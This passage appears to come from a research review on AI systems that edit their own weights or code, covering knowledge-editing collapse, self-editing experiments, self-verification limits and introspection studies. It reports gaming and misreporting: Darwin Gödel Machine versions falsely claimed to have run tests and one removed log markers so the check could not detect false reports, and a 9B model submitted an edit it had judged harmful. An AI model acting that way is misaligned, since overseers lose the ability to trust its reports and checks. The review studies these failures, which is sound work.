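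*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) found that editing methods that did not account for earlier edits made the weights grow rapidly, and language understanding declined substantially within a few hundred edits. A method designed to give the same result as making all the edits in one batch preserved language understanding after 10,000 edits. The tests covered general knowledge, sentiment, grammar and inference.

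In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) link the collapse to the few directions along which each table of weights has its strongest effects. Repeated edits gradually disrupt these directions. Protecting them substantially preserved general abilities in trials of up to 20,000 edits. Collapse is therefore not inevitable, but an editor has to take account of earlier edits.

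*AlphaEdit* (2024) applies the third defence to editing. Let K₀ be a table of keys for existing knowledge and Δ the change an editor wants to make. The method multiplies Δ by a matrix P that filters out its effect on those keys, so that

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

In practice, it allows changes in directions that the sample of existing keys barely uses. The protection can only be as good as the sample, and it covers one layer's output at a time.

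### What benchmarks catch and miss

Tests of editing usually check whether the model gives the new fact, whether it still does when the question is reworded, and whether its answers about unrelated facts stay the same. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) shows that even the first of these is easy to mismeasure. For single edits to Llama 2 7B, the editing technique ROME succeeded 95.5 per cent of the time on the standard test but 58.5 per cent under realistic conditions. The standard test supplied the earlier words of the correct answer when testing each next word, so an early mistake by the model could not affect the rest of its answer.

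Tests of edited facts can also miss a collapse in the model's general ability. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) reports making 1,000 edits in each of five combinations of model and editing method. Three of the five fell to about chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, yet all the edits still counted as successful. In one of the three, Qwen 2.5 7B edited with AlphaEdit, the score fell from 62.75 to 27.5 per cent on four-option questions, where guessing would score about 25 per cent.

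Anand estimated the existing keys from 20,000 samples of text instead of the usual 100,000, which may have weakened AlphaEdit and MEMIT. The third method that collapsed, a form of fine-tuning, doesn't use those samples. A single run of MMLU would have revealed all three collapses.

Multiple-choice tests can also miss most of the ability a model loses when its weights are changed. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two super weights in OLMo-7B, the model became very bad at predicting text, and its perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024. Yet its accuracy on four-option science questions fell only from 73 to 60.5 per cent, because it could often still rank the right option above the wrong ones. Joshi and colleagues found that most forgetting showed up when models had to write code, solve mathematics problems or follow instructions, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable.

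In the main experiment, Anand looked for damage that neither kind of test measures. Anand gave Qwen 2.5 7B questions about 174 facts that no edit had touched, along with passages that agreed or disagreed with the model's own answer. Some of the conflicting passages presented a genuine update, while others made false claims. Anand then measured how strongly the model preferred the passage's answer to its own.

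After 1,000 edits by a cautious form of fine-tuning, the model's MMLU score was still 62.75 per cent, but its confidence had become a much worse guide to which source to believe. Anand reports that the error rate on the most confident quarter of decisions rose from 21.7 to 34.2 per cent. Changing the same layers randomly by a similar amount had almost no effect. In a search test where each question came with a correct, an outdated and a misleading document, accuracy fell from 59.2 to 47.1 per cent.

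This is serious for a self-modifying agent, which has to weigh outside evidence about each upgrade against its own beliefs. The evidence for the effect comes from one researcher, and on a second model its size varied more than threefold with the order of the same edits. The cautious fine-tuning also tripled the model's perplexity, so a perplexity check would have revealed a problem, but not what the problem was. Random damage that raised perplexity nearly as much did less harm to the model's judgement of sources but cut its MMLU score to 37 per cent.

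A few tests can be enough to check for the more familiar losses. Joshi and colleagues found that three tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests, led them to the same training settings as their full set of nine. Three were enough because most of the nine scores tended to rise and fall together. An ability such as weighing conflicting sources can deteriorate while exam scores stay level, so it needs its own test.

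## What happened when AI systems rewrote themselves?

Recent AI systems have improved themselves by editing their own weights or code. But most of the edits they tried had no effect or made them worse, and the improvements depended largely on tests that researchers designed.

Three preprints (papers posted before peer review) from November 2026 describe language models that changed some of their own weights by writing new values for them, without training. All three used Qwen3.5 models, in which a label such as 27B means 27 billion weights.

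### Eight sessions with a 27B model

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights and to mathematics problems with known answers. Each session began with the model's graded answers to 256 practice problems. The model could then write code to change its weights and compare the edited version with the unedited one on the same problems. It could also read its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The model doing the editing ran on the original weights throughout the session, so a bad edit could not impair the reasoning it used to judge the edited copy.

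The model's main weakness was that it often kept thinking until it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens, and an unfinished answer counted as wrong. In one session's opening diagnosis, 35 per cent of answers ran out of tokens, while nearly all the finished ones were right. One unfinished answer had repeated the same four sentences, beginning with "The final answer is 6", until it hit the limit.

For the main experiment, the researchers set aside 300 practice problems that the model could not read or use. When the model proposed keeping an edit, their software tested it once on 256 of these problems and reported the result. The model then decided whether to submit the edit or withdraw it. The researchers evaluated each submitted edit on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each. The original model scored 57.2 per cent on these problems.

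In three of the first eight sessions, the model rejected every edit after running its own tests. The table shows the other five sessions, with gains in percentage points.

| Session | Gain on reserved problems | Decision | Gain on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | Submitted | 0.5 |
| 2 | 6.6 | Submitted | 4.0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | Withdrawn | Not tested |
| 6 | 0.2 | Withdrawn | Not tested |
| 8 | 2.5 | Submitted | 6.6 |

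The gains on new problems in sessions 2 and 8 were statistically significant, but the gain in session 1 could easily be due to chance. The reserved test could not rank the edits. Sessions 1 and 8 had the same score on it, though session 1's edit added half a point on new problems and session 8's added 6.6. The test allowed only 4,096 tokens per answer, and its standard error, the typical size of its chance error, was more than a point.

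Fan and colleagues plot the accuracy of the model in use after each session, which rises from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent and never falls. Every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before, so session 8 did not build on session 2. Accuracy never fell because the three submitted edits happened to arrive in order from worst to best, which would occur by chance one time in six. If session 8 had come first, accuracy would have fallen when session 2's edit replaced it.

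The gain of 6.6 points is the best of eight separate attempts. Two earlier sessions, under slightly different rules, produced no submitted edit. The gain is not evidence that improvements compound, which would require a later edit to add to an earlier one.

In its best edit, the model simply added 0.5 to one setting in all 48 of its linear-attention layers, which keep a running summary of the text and gradually forget it. The model's explanation was that the change made these layers forget faster, so its long reasoning got stuck less often. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6 to 26.1 per cent, a drop slightly larger than the rise in accuracy. The model probably became more accurate because it finished more answers, rather than because it got better at mathematics.

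### A test that could not show the damage

An earlier version of the experiment had no reserved problems, so each model relied only on its own tests. The smaller models did badly. Nine in ten of the 2B model's attempts to run code failed, and it wrote that it was "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4B model ran 17 comparisons. In each, the unedited version solved 40 to 50 per cent of the problems and the edited version solved none. The model kept adding edits anyway and withdrew them only at the end of the session.

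The 9B model submitted an edit that took its accuracy on 200 new problems from 47.5 per cent to zero. Every answer became garbled text that ran to the token limit. It had run 18 comparisons, but only on a few problems that it already got wrong, so none of them could show a drop in accuracy. It submitted the edit even though it had concluded that its changes "made things worse or had no effect".

The 27B model used its tests much better. In its first session, it found that its hidden states repeated every 32 tokens while it was stuck in a loop, and it wrote an edit to weaken the pattern. The edit helped on ten looping problems that the model had picked but made almost no difference on a broader set of thirty, so the model tried to withdraw it. This failed because the researchers' software did not run the code in the model's final message, and the rejected edit stayed in storage. The researchers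 counted the session as a withdrawal. In a system that installed whatever was in storage, the same fault would have put the rejected edit into use.

In its second session, the 27B model submitted an edit that had gained 7.3 points on 39 practice problems but gained only 1.1 on the 490 new ones. The shorter token limit in the practice tests may explain part of the difference, but the model had also used those practice problems to find the edit.

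Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify emerges with scale. They base this on one complete self-editing session for each of the smaller models, so the pattern is plausible but not yet measured. They also say scale improved the experiments around the edit more than the edit itself. The 9B model's failure fits this, since testing on a fair sample of problems would have immediately exposed the flaw in its edit.

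### Repairing a damaged copy

The same researchers damaged a copy of the 27B model by filling eight rows of one table of weights with random noise. The copy solved none of 200 new problems. They told the original model only that some values in the copy were corrupted. The original compared the largest weight in each of many tables with that table's median, found one 1,397 times the median, and capped the extreme values. The repaired copy solved 33 per cent of the problems, against 58.5 per cent for the original.

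The model had also capped weights in 19 undamaged tables. When the researchers applied only its change to the damaged table, the copy solved 55 per cent. The model had found the fault, but its changes to working parts lowered the score by 22 points. Its tests did not reveal this because they compared the repaired copy with a damaged one that solved nothing, so even a flawed repair looked like a large gain.

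This experiment can't show whether an agent could recover from damage to its own reasoning, because the undamaged original model did all the reasoning. The damage was also unusually easy to spot. Noise a third as strong had barely reduced the model's accuracy, so the researchers used noise strong enough to break it, which made the bad values stand out.

### A small model and a strict examiner

In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) let a much smaller model, with 0.8 billion weights, edit itself more directly. Each accepted edit changed both the model that answered questions and the model that proposed the next edit, so a mistake could affect later proposals.

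The model chose one or two tables of weights from a list, saw some of their values and statistics, and proposed a change such as multiplying a block of weights by a number. A fixed program then tested the edited model on two batches of practice questions with known answers. The program alone decided whether to keep the edit, and kept it only if the total number of correct answers rose by a set amount and neither batch's score fell.

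On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best result rose from 11.8 to 62.2 per cent. On MATH500, which is harder, it rose from 7.0 to 32.2 per cent. One version reached 24.2 per cent on MATH500 with changes to only 16 numbers. These results are the best of many runs. The researchers also chose six runs for each set of problems in advance and tested them regardless of how they turned out. Those runs gained an average of 24.7 percentage points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH500.

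The model's explanations gave little sign that it understood why its edits worked. Its most successful single proposal on GSM8K multiplied a block of weights by −1.979, which it had just read as the average of a different table. It explained that the weights had been multiplied by this number by mistake and that it was undoing the error. Undoing a multiplication requires division, so the edit did the opposite of what the explanation claimed. Correct answers still rose from 12 to 78 on one practice batch and from 20 to 87 on the other, out of 128 each. The full explanation for another accepted edit was "The cost of one chair is $11", copied from an answer to a practice question.

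The model's choice of where to edit depended on the order of the list of tables. When the researchers listed the tables by layer, 62 per cent of its valid edits went to the first layer, compared with 2.9 per cent when they shuffled the list. The first layer was a good place to edit, but the model seems to have chosen it by starting at the top of the list.

### Random edits and a frozen editor

If luck and selection explain these gains, a program that edits at random should do about as well. Ling and colleagues tested this with the shuffled list and the same number of tries. On GSM8K, the best random result was 32.8 per cent and the model's was 31.9 per cent. The model did better on MATH500, where it reached 17.3 per cent and random search found no improvement, though random search reached 13.6 per cent with about 70 per cent more tries. The researchers did not run random search with the ordered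 list, which produced the scores above 60 per cent, so the model's contribution to those scores is unclear.

In another version of the experiment, the original, unedited model made all the proposals. On average, it did about as well as the version whose editor kept changing. The self-edits made the model better at school mathematics, but there is no sign that they made it better at editing itself, which recursive self-improvement requires.

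The starting model was unusually easy to improve. It did not finish answering about 90 per cent of the questions, usually because it was repeating itself, so almost any edit that stopped the repetition could raise its score. Nearly every answer that an edit made correct was one the original model had not finished.

Even so, random edits were much more likely to hurt than help. The researchers applied 352 random edits one at a time to the original model and tested each on 128 school mathematics questions from GSM8K. They compared each score with the range containing the middle 90 per cent of the unedited model's scores, which varied by chance. Scores fell below this range for 78 edits and rose above it for 24. If no edit had any effect, about 18 would be expected on each side. A few edits did help. With the best one, which multiplied 4,096 weights by −2, the model scored 22.3 per cent on the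 full test.

### Accepted edits that did not help

With the shuffled list, scores on separate validation questions fell in more than 40 per cent of the rounds in which the program kept an edit. The acceptance test was weak because each batch had only 32 questions and an edit needed only one extra correct answer in total to pass. Suppose a model gets 12 per cent of the questions right and an edit has no effect. If the scores before and after vary independently, the edit still passes about 31 per cent of the time. In a round with twelve such edits, the program would almost certainly keep at least one.

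The 40 per cent figure suggests that many of the accepted edits did no good. It doesn't show that 40 per cent of them were harmful, because validation scores also vary by chance, and a useless edit would seem to lower them about half the time. Even with 128 questions in each batch and a requirement of three extra correct answers, a third of such rounds on mathematics competition problems ended with a lower validation score.

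This study did let edits build on one another. The luckiest models kept improving, but when the researchers continued twelve runs on competition problems for eight more rounds, the accepted edits did not change validation accuracy on average. In one run they had chosen in advance, the MATH500 score fell steadily from 28.4 to 23.4 per cent.

### One accepted edit in four nights

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a second study from Fan's group, used the 27B model as an agent in a text simulation of household tasks, such as cooling a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The agent did the tasks during simulated days, then studied its record and edited its weights at night. Once an edit was accepted, the edited model both did the tasks and reasoned about later edits.

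The agent could compare an edited version with its current self on the same tasks, and the software labelled any difference smaller than two standard errors as noise. Once a night, the agent could request a confirmation test on 256 reserved tasks. It then decided whether to submit the edit, and was instructed to do so only if the fault had clearly decreased and the edited version was not clearly completing fewer tasks.

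The problem was again that the agent failed to finish. The researchers limited each reply to 512 tokens, and a reply that hit the limit before naming an action wasted a step. The agent wasted 45.9 per cent of its steps this way on the final test. Raising the limit might have fixed some of this without any change to the weights, though the replies would have been longer.

On the second night, the agent found a pattern in its hidden states that distinguished short replies from those that hit the limit. It tried edits in two late layers, which made no clear difference, then tried an earlier layer. Its first edit there seemed to make replies longer, so it reversed the change and made it stronger. After the reversed edit did clearly better across five tests, the agent asked for confirmation and submitted an edit to one of the model's 1,184 tables of weights.

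The edit reduced wasted steps by 6.3 points on the reserved tasks and by 6.4 on new ones. Task completion on new tasks rose from 41.6 to 45.2 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval for the gain: 1.9 to 5.2 points). This estimate comes from thousands of attempts under a plan the researchers had fixed in advance, so it is among the best-supported results in the three preprints. But the improvement was uneven. When the old and new versions attempted the same task with the same random seed, which fixes the chance element in a model's replies, only the new version succeeded in 15.5 per cent of pairs and only the old version in 11.9 per cent.

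The agent kept no changes on the other three nights. On the first of these, its comparisons typically covered only 16 tasks. The researchers then required comparisons on short attempts to cover at least 64 tasks and report more sensitive measures, and the agent's only success came the next night. One night under the old rules is too few to show that the new rules caused the success, but it was the researchers, not the agent, who improved the tests.

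On the fourth night, the agent completed more tasks in its own practice tests after an edit, though never by more than two standard errors. It did no better on the reserved tasks, so it withdrew the edit and wrote that the earlier improvement was "likely overfitting" to the tasks it had practised on. The loop was designed to let improvements build on one another, but this didn't happen because only one edit was accepted in four nights.

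The reserved test also stopped a smaller model from keeping a failed edit. The 9B version edited two tables of weights without running any comparison, because it had written its request for a test in the wrong place and then waited for results that could not come. When it ran out of turns, the software ran the reserved test anyway, the edit failed and the model withdrew it. In the mathematics study, which had no such test, the 9B model had submitted the edit that reduced its score to zero. The tasks and edits were different, and each result comes from one run, but the contrast is what one would expect if the reserved test protected the model from bad edits.

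### Rewriting the code around a model

An agent can also rewrite the program that uses its weights without changing the weights themselves. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and four colleagues introduced in 2025 and presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but it tests changes on benchmarks instead of proving that they are useful.

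The system starts with one coding agent and builds an archive of modified versions. In each round, it picks a version from the archive, and that version examines its own failures and changes its code. The researchers' software then scores the result on programming problems. A version that scores worse than its parent can still enter the archive if it works well enough to edit code, because it may lead to a better version later. So not every upgrade has to succeed, and the system can return to an older version when a line of changes fails.

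The best version raised the score on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The system also did better than a variant in which the original agent made all the changes. With Ling's small model, by contrast, a frozen editor did just as well. One likely reason for the difference is that modifying a coding agent is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at modifying itself.

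The Darwin Gödel Machine also defeated a check on its own output. Some versions had falsely reported running software tests. The researchers asked the system to fix this and scored it using markers in the agent's logs that showed whether it had really used a tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, so the check could no longer detect false reports. As with the heuristic H59 in EURISKO, the score rose because the system could alter the records it was based on.

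### Understanding or selection

Ling's small model is the clearest case of success through selection. It supplied guesses, most of them invalid or useless, and a fixed program that had the correct answers picked out the few that worked. The 27B model showed more evidence of understanding, because it identified its own failure from the record and chose a sensible statistic to find the damaged table among many.

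It is less clear how much that understanding contributed to the model's best edit. In session 8, the model changed one setting by the same amount in every linear-attention layer. In session 1, it had made a larger change to the same setting in seven of those layers and gained almost nothing. Of the two edits it withdrew, one raised a related setting and the other lowered it. This looks more like an informed search than knowledge of which change would work. Ling and colleagues recommend comparing such results with random search that has the same tools and number of tries, but Fan and colleagues did not do this for the eight sessions.

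The small model's most successful edits also changed how quickly a linear-attention layer forgets. One model found this kind of change through analysis, and the other found it by starting at the top of a list. Both belong to the same family and tend to reason for too long, so that part of the network may offer easy gains. Studies of other model families by other teams would show whether the results depend on this shared weakness.

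The weight-editing studies are also weak evidence about faults that are harder to see, such as the poorer judgement of sources that Anand found after repeated edits. They measured faults that are easy to detect, such as replies that ran out of tokens and wrong answers to mathematics problems.

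## Does the ability to check oneself keep up with growing complexity?

An agent's ability to check itself keeps up with growing complexity best when the agent can test its answers against something definite, such as the rules of a puzzle or the result of running a program. It keeps up less well when the agent must rely on its own judgment, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot, especially for the model that made them. There is little evidence on whether an agent's ability to detect damage to its own weights keeps up.

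### Two ways it could go

Turchin raised the worry that as a system grows, the number of ways it can fail rises faster than the number it can check. Suppose the depot planner has 20 settings, each on or off, and any combination might hide a fault. At a thousand tests a second, it can try all million or so combinations in under 18 minutes. With 40 settings, testing all of the roughly trillion combinations would take 35 years. Even if the larger planner tested a thousand times faster, it would need almost two weeks.

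The opposite view is that a more capable system is also better at checking itself, and can do so without testing every combination. If the planner can establish that its 40 settings fall into eight independent groups of five, it needs only 8 × 2⁵ = 256 tests, or 32 for a change within one group. A clever enough agent could rebuild itself in separate parts to stay easy to test. This is realistic for well-organized code, but less so for a neural network, where many abilities share the same weights.

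### What theory rules out

Some results in mathematics and computer science seem to confirm the worry that self-checking can't keep up with growing complexity. One is that no system can contain a complete simulation of itself that runs at full speed alongside everything else it does. If the planner has 1,000 bits of memory, all in use, a copy of its current state needs another 1,000 bits, plus more to run the copy. The copy would also be running its own simulation. If each simulated step takes at least one real step, the simulation can never get far enough ahead to show the planner what it is about to do.

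An agent therefore can't monitor everything it does in real time, but it doesn't need to in order to check an upgrade. The planner can run the candidate on a second computer, or slowly overnight, and look closely only at the part that changed.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what programs do, such as always finding the shortest route. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever stop.

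Suppose someone had a procedure for recognizing perfect planners and one perfect planner, G. To find out whether a given program P ever stops, they could write a new program that runs P, discards the result and then runs G. The new program is a perfect planner if and only if P stops. The procedure would therefore solve Turing's halting problem, which is impossible.

But an agent considering an upgrade doesn't have to judge every possible program. It can reject any candidate it can't verify, as Milawa does when a new proof checker comes without an acceptable proof. It can also limit itself to candidates it knows how to analyse, such as routines that go through a fixed list of roads once and stop. Löb's theorem similarly rules out a general proof of the agent's own soundness, but not a proof that a particular routine works. Rice's theorem applies to agents of every size, so it gives no reason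 to think checking falls behind as they grow.

In lectures in the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann considered the related question of whether a machine can build another as complex as itself. He argued that machines above a certain threshold of complexity can build copies of themselves, or even more complex machines. A machine seems to need a full plan of the machine it builds as well as the equipment to build it, which should make each generation simpler than the last, but he argued that this happens only below the threshold.

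His design had a constructor that builds whatever a written description specifies, a copier that duplicates the description, and a controller that runs them in turn. Given a description of all three, the machine builds a second set and gives it a copy of the description. The description doesn't have to contain a description of itself, because the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. If someone adds another device to the description, the offspring will include that device and pass it on, so the offspring will be more complex than its parent.

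Complexity can therefore grow without degeneration. But the copier reproduces mistakes in the description as faithfully as everything else, and no part of the design tests whether the added device is useful. Experiments are needed to find out whether an agent that can build something more complex than itself can also judge it.

### The gap between answering and checking

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much language models gain by checking their own work. They defined the generation-verification gap as the improvement when a model filters its answers by its own judgement. In the simplest case,

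gap = accuracy of the answers it keeps − accuracy of all its answers

Suppose 60 of a model's 100 answers are right. If it keeps 54 of those and 20 of the 40 wrong ones, 73 per cent of the answers it keeps are right, and the gap is 13 points. If it keeps 54 right answers and 36 wrong ones, 60 per cent of the answers it keeps are right, and the gap is zero.

The smallest models in the study could not improve their mathematics by checking their own work. With the more stable ways of asking for a verdict, the gain from checking grew with training computation when measured as a share of the room left for improvement, but not when measured in percentage points. Measuring the share takes into account that a model already right 99 per cent of the time can gain at most one point.

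The benefit of checking depended as much on the task as on the model's size. On trivia questions, checking added less than one point for every model, probably because recognizing an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. On small Sudoku puzzles, most models gained nothing, even though the rules make a finished grid easy to check. Only the largest improved, with Qwen2 72B rising from 8.8 to about 26 per cent.

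Song and colleagues also repeatedly trained models on answers that the models themselves had approved. The gap shrank to almost nothing within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models from 7 to 72 billion weights. The models' answers also became less varied, so they were less likely to find a right answer when given many attempts.

### Stronger models make subtler mistakes

An upgrade can make an agent better at checking itself, but it also changes the mistakes the agent has to find. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68 per cent of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17 per cent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. As checkers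 improved, their accuracy on hard mathematics problems levelled off at around 65 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

A checker can catch a smaller share of a strong model's mistakes and still let fewer through, because the model makes fewer to begin with. If a weak model gets 50 answers in 100 wrong and the checker catches 68 per cent of them, 16 go undetected. If a strong model gets 15 wrong and the checker catches 17 per cent, about 12 go undetected. The strong model is more reliable overall, but its checks reveal much less about what is still wrong with it.

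Models gain least from checking their own answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine sets of tasks and found the largest gains when a model checked answers from a model in a different family. The better a model was at solving problems, the more often it accepted its own wrong answers.

This result may differ from the earlier finding that self-checking improves with training computation because the earlier study used older models. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96 per cent of Qwen3's answers, compared with 1 or 2 per cent for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. A separate check may add little because the newer models have already corrected the mistakes they can detect. An agent checking an upgrade to itself most needs to find the mistakes that remain.

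A model might accept its own mistakes simply because they are subtle. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well models check difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble finding errors in its own answers, but GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's answers.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, separated the two explanations. They had six small models judge their own and one another's wrong answers about medical images, without being told which model had written each one. Even after allowing for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds that a judge accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it had written the answer itself. Answering again without seeing the first answer didn't help much, since the models repeated the same or a compatible error 79 per cent of the time.

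A more specific check worked better. The model identified a visible detail that would distinguish two possible answers, then examined the image for that detail without being shown either answer. This caught 24 per cent of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but also overturned 12 per cent of the right ones.

Training can improve self-checking without making a model larger. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models got much better at judging their own solutions after training in judging. Size is also a poor predictor of self-checking ability across model families. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), self-checking improved with size among Qwen models but was weak or harmful in a DeepSeek model of similar size.

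### Recognizing what one can no longer recall

An agent that has lost the ability to produce an answer may still be able to check one, so it might notice that its new answers are wrong. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight models, which learned to recognize a fact before they could recall it. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more gradually.

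Recognition was less useful after a deliberate update. When Davidson and colleagues changed a fact in the training data, the models gave the new answer but confirmed both the old and the new one as correct. An agent would have to ask itself about both answers to discover the contradiction, because the update would appear to have worked if it asked only about the new one.

### What models notice about their own internals

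A model might also detect damage by noticing something odd in its own hidden states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this at Anthropic with a method called concept injection. Lindsey recorded the hidden states that a word such as "dust" produced and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's hidden states while it answered a question about whether it detected an injected thought.

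At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported that a concept had been injected and named it in about 20 per cent of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the models in public use reported one.

If an agent notices alterations to itself only 20 per cent of the time, its silence is weak evidence that nothing has altered it. Suppose the chance of an alteration is 10 per cent. If the agent reports nothing, that chance falls only to about 8 per cent. A report is much more informative, but its value depends on the false-alarm rate. Even 100 trials without a false alarm can't rule out a rate of up to about 3 per cent, and at that rate a report would raise the chance of an alteration only to 43 per cent.

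Later work makes very low false-alarm rates more plausible, but also suggests that a model may detect that something is wrong without being able to identify it. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a model that handles images and text gave only three false reports in 972 trials. Another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, reported 61 per cent of injected concepts but named the right one in only 3.3 per cent of trials. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises the possibility that such models are only sensitive to irregularities, without real knowledge of their own states. That sensitivity would still help to find damage, provided that the damaged model could detect the damage as an irregularity.

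The ability to check oneself shows no clear trend with model size. The two models that did best in Lindsey's study were also the most capable, but performance among the others did not closely follow capability. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights and found no ability to tell whether their computation had changed. The models rated an altered run as more suspicious than an unaltered one 50.07 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

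However, detection can depend heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) raised the detection rate of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent by giving it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model that fails to report a change may therefore still have an internal sign of it.

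### Reading a model from outside

The models that Ferrara tested contained the information they failed to report. A linear probe, a simple program trained to sort hidden states into altered and unaltered, was right 95.8 per cent of the time for one model and 75 per cent for another. Ferrara also tested a model fine-tuned to report such changes, and it correctly identified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found clear signs of injection inside their model, but these signs weakened in the final layers, just before the model answered.

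An agent with access to its own hidden states can use instruments like these on itself, much as Fan's 27B model did when it diagnosed its own loops. The agent then relies on a measurement instead of its impression of itself, although it still has to interpret the result.

A probe can be trusted only for the kind of change it has learned to recognize. Ferrara's fine-tuned model handled changes it had not seen in training, but they belonged to the same class as the training examples. The experiments also altered the model's activity while it was running, not its weights. Building a probe for subtle damage from fine-tuning would first require examples of that damage, which may look quite different from a sudden injection.

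### When the tests run out

Outside tests have trouble keeping up too. A common measure of an AI agent is its 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the agent is predicted to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If an upgrade cut an agent's horizon from 30 hours to 20, these tasks could not reliably show the loss.

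When the research organization METR (2026) enlarged the task set in January, it more than doubled the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours, but these still made up only 31 of the 228 tasks. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting errors in the human task times might lower leading models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, with a plausible range from no reduction to 60 per cent.

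Longer tasks take more work to build and calibrate. Timing three people on each of 100 one-hour tasks takes 300 hours. For 40-hour tasks, it takes 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person. A more capable agent could help write the tasks, but it may not test for problems it doesn't recognize.

Faulty questions also matter more as systems improve. Audits by the research organization Epoch AI in June 2026 and by OpenAI in July 2026 found many faulty problems in leading benchmarks. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 10 of a benchmark's 100 problems, so a model gets no credit for solving them correctly. A model that solves half of the sound problems appears to fail 55, including the 10 with wrong answers in the key. Those 10 make up most of the roughly 12 apparent failures of a model that solves 98 per cent of the sound problems. An agent that used such a score to choose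 its upgrades might eventually favour a candidate because it reproduced the errors in the key.

### Where checking scales

Self-checking keeps up best on tasks with a quick and exact test, because the test stays reliable however capable the agent becomes. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that such tests exist only in formal fields, where a proof checker, a running program or the rules of a game can determine whether an answer is correct. Other verifiers, including human raters and language models, eventually reward false claims if a system optimizes hard enough against them.

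An imperfect checker can still be useful. In a simple model in the same paper, a checker's scores have a correlation of ρ with true quality, and choosing the highest-scoring of N candidates gives ρ times the gain of a perfect checker. At ρ = 0.5, the agent gets half the possible gain, even with 4,096 candidates. But this assumes that the correlation stays the same, and a long search for high scores may find answers that score well because of the checker's mistakes.

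Gathering evidence is a more promising way to check work outside formal fields. *VeriHarness* (2026) addresses the problem that the strongest available model has no stronger model to judge it. The model tests its own answers against files and other evidence in its working environment, even when all its attempts agree on a claim. This kind of checking could improve with ability, since a more capable agent can design better experiments.

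For many systems, the relevant measurements don't exist yet. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) covers self-improving agents that work with images and other media as well as text. It reports that nobody has estimated the difference between how accurately such an agent's own model produces answers and how accurately it checks them. There is equally little evidence about agents damaging their own weights, and Fan's comparison of large and small models uses very few sessions.

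## When is it rational to accept, delay or refuse an upgrade?

An agent should accept an upgrade if it expects to gain more than it loses, and delay if a better test is worth the wait. Refusing all upgrades forever is rational only under strong assumptions. But small errors in these choices can greatly damage the agent over many upgrades, and an upgrade may change its goals as well as its abilities.

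### A bet with two outcomes

Suppose an upgrade has a probability p of succeeding. Success gains the agent G compared with keeping the incumbent, and failure costs it L. The agent should accept if

pG > (1 − p)L

which is the same as p > L/(G + L). If success would add 10 per cent to the agent's total prospects and failure would destroy them all, p must exceed 1/1.1, or about 0.91. If failure would cost only 2 per cent of its prospects, any p above about 0.17 is enough.

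The agent has to estimate p, and a flawed estimate can reverse the decision. For example, the agent that misread ten passes of a flawed self-test put p at 98 per cent when it was 76 per cent. If it stood either to gain 10 per cent or to lose everything, it would accept an upgrade it should refuse.

### How small risks add up

If each change carries an independent 1 per cent chance of undetected ruin, the agent has a 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, chance of still being intact after 100 changes. Yet each change may be a good bet on its own. With a gain of 10 per cent, a p of 0.99 is well above the threshold.

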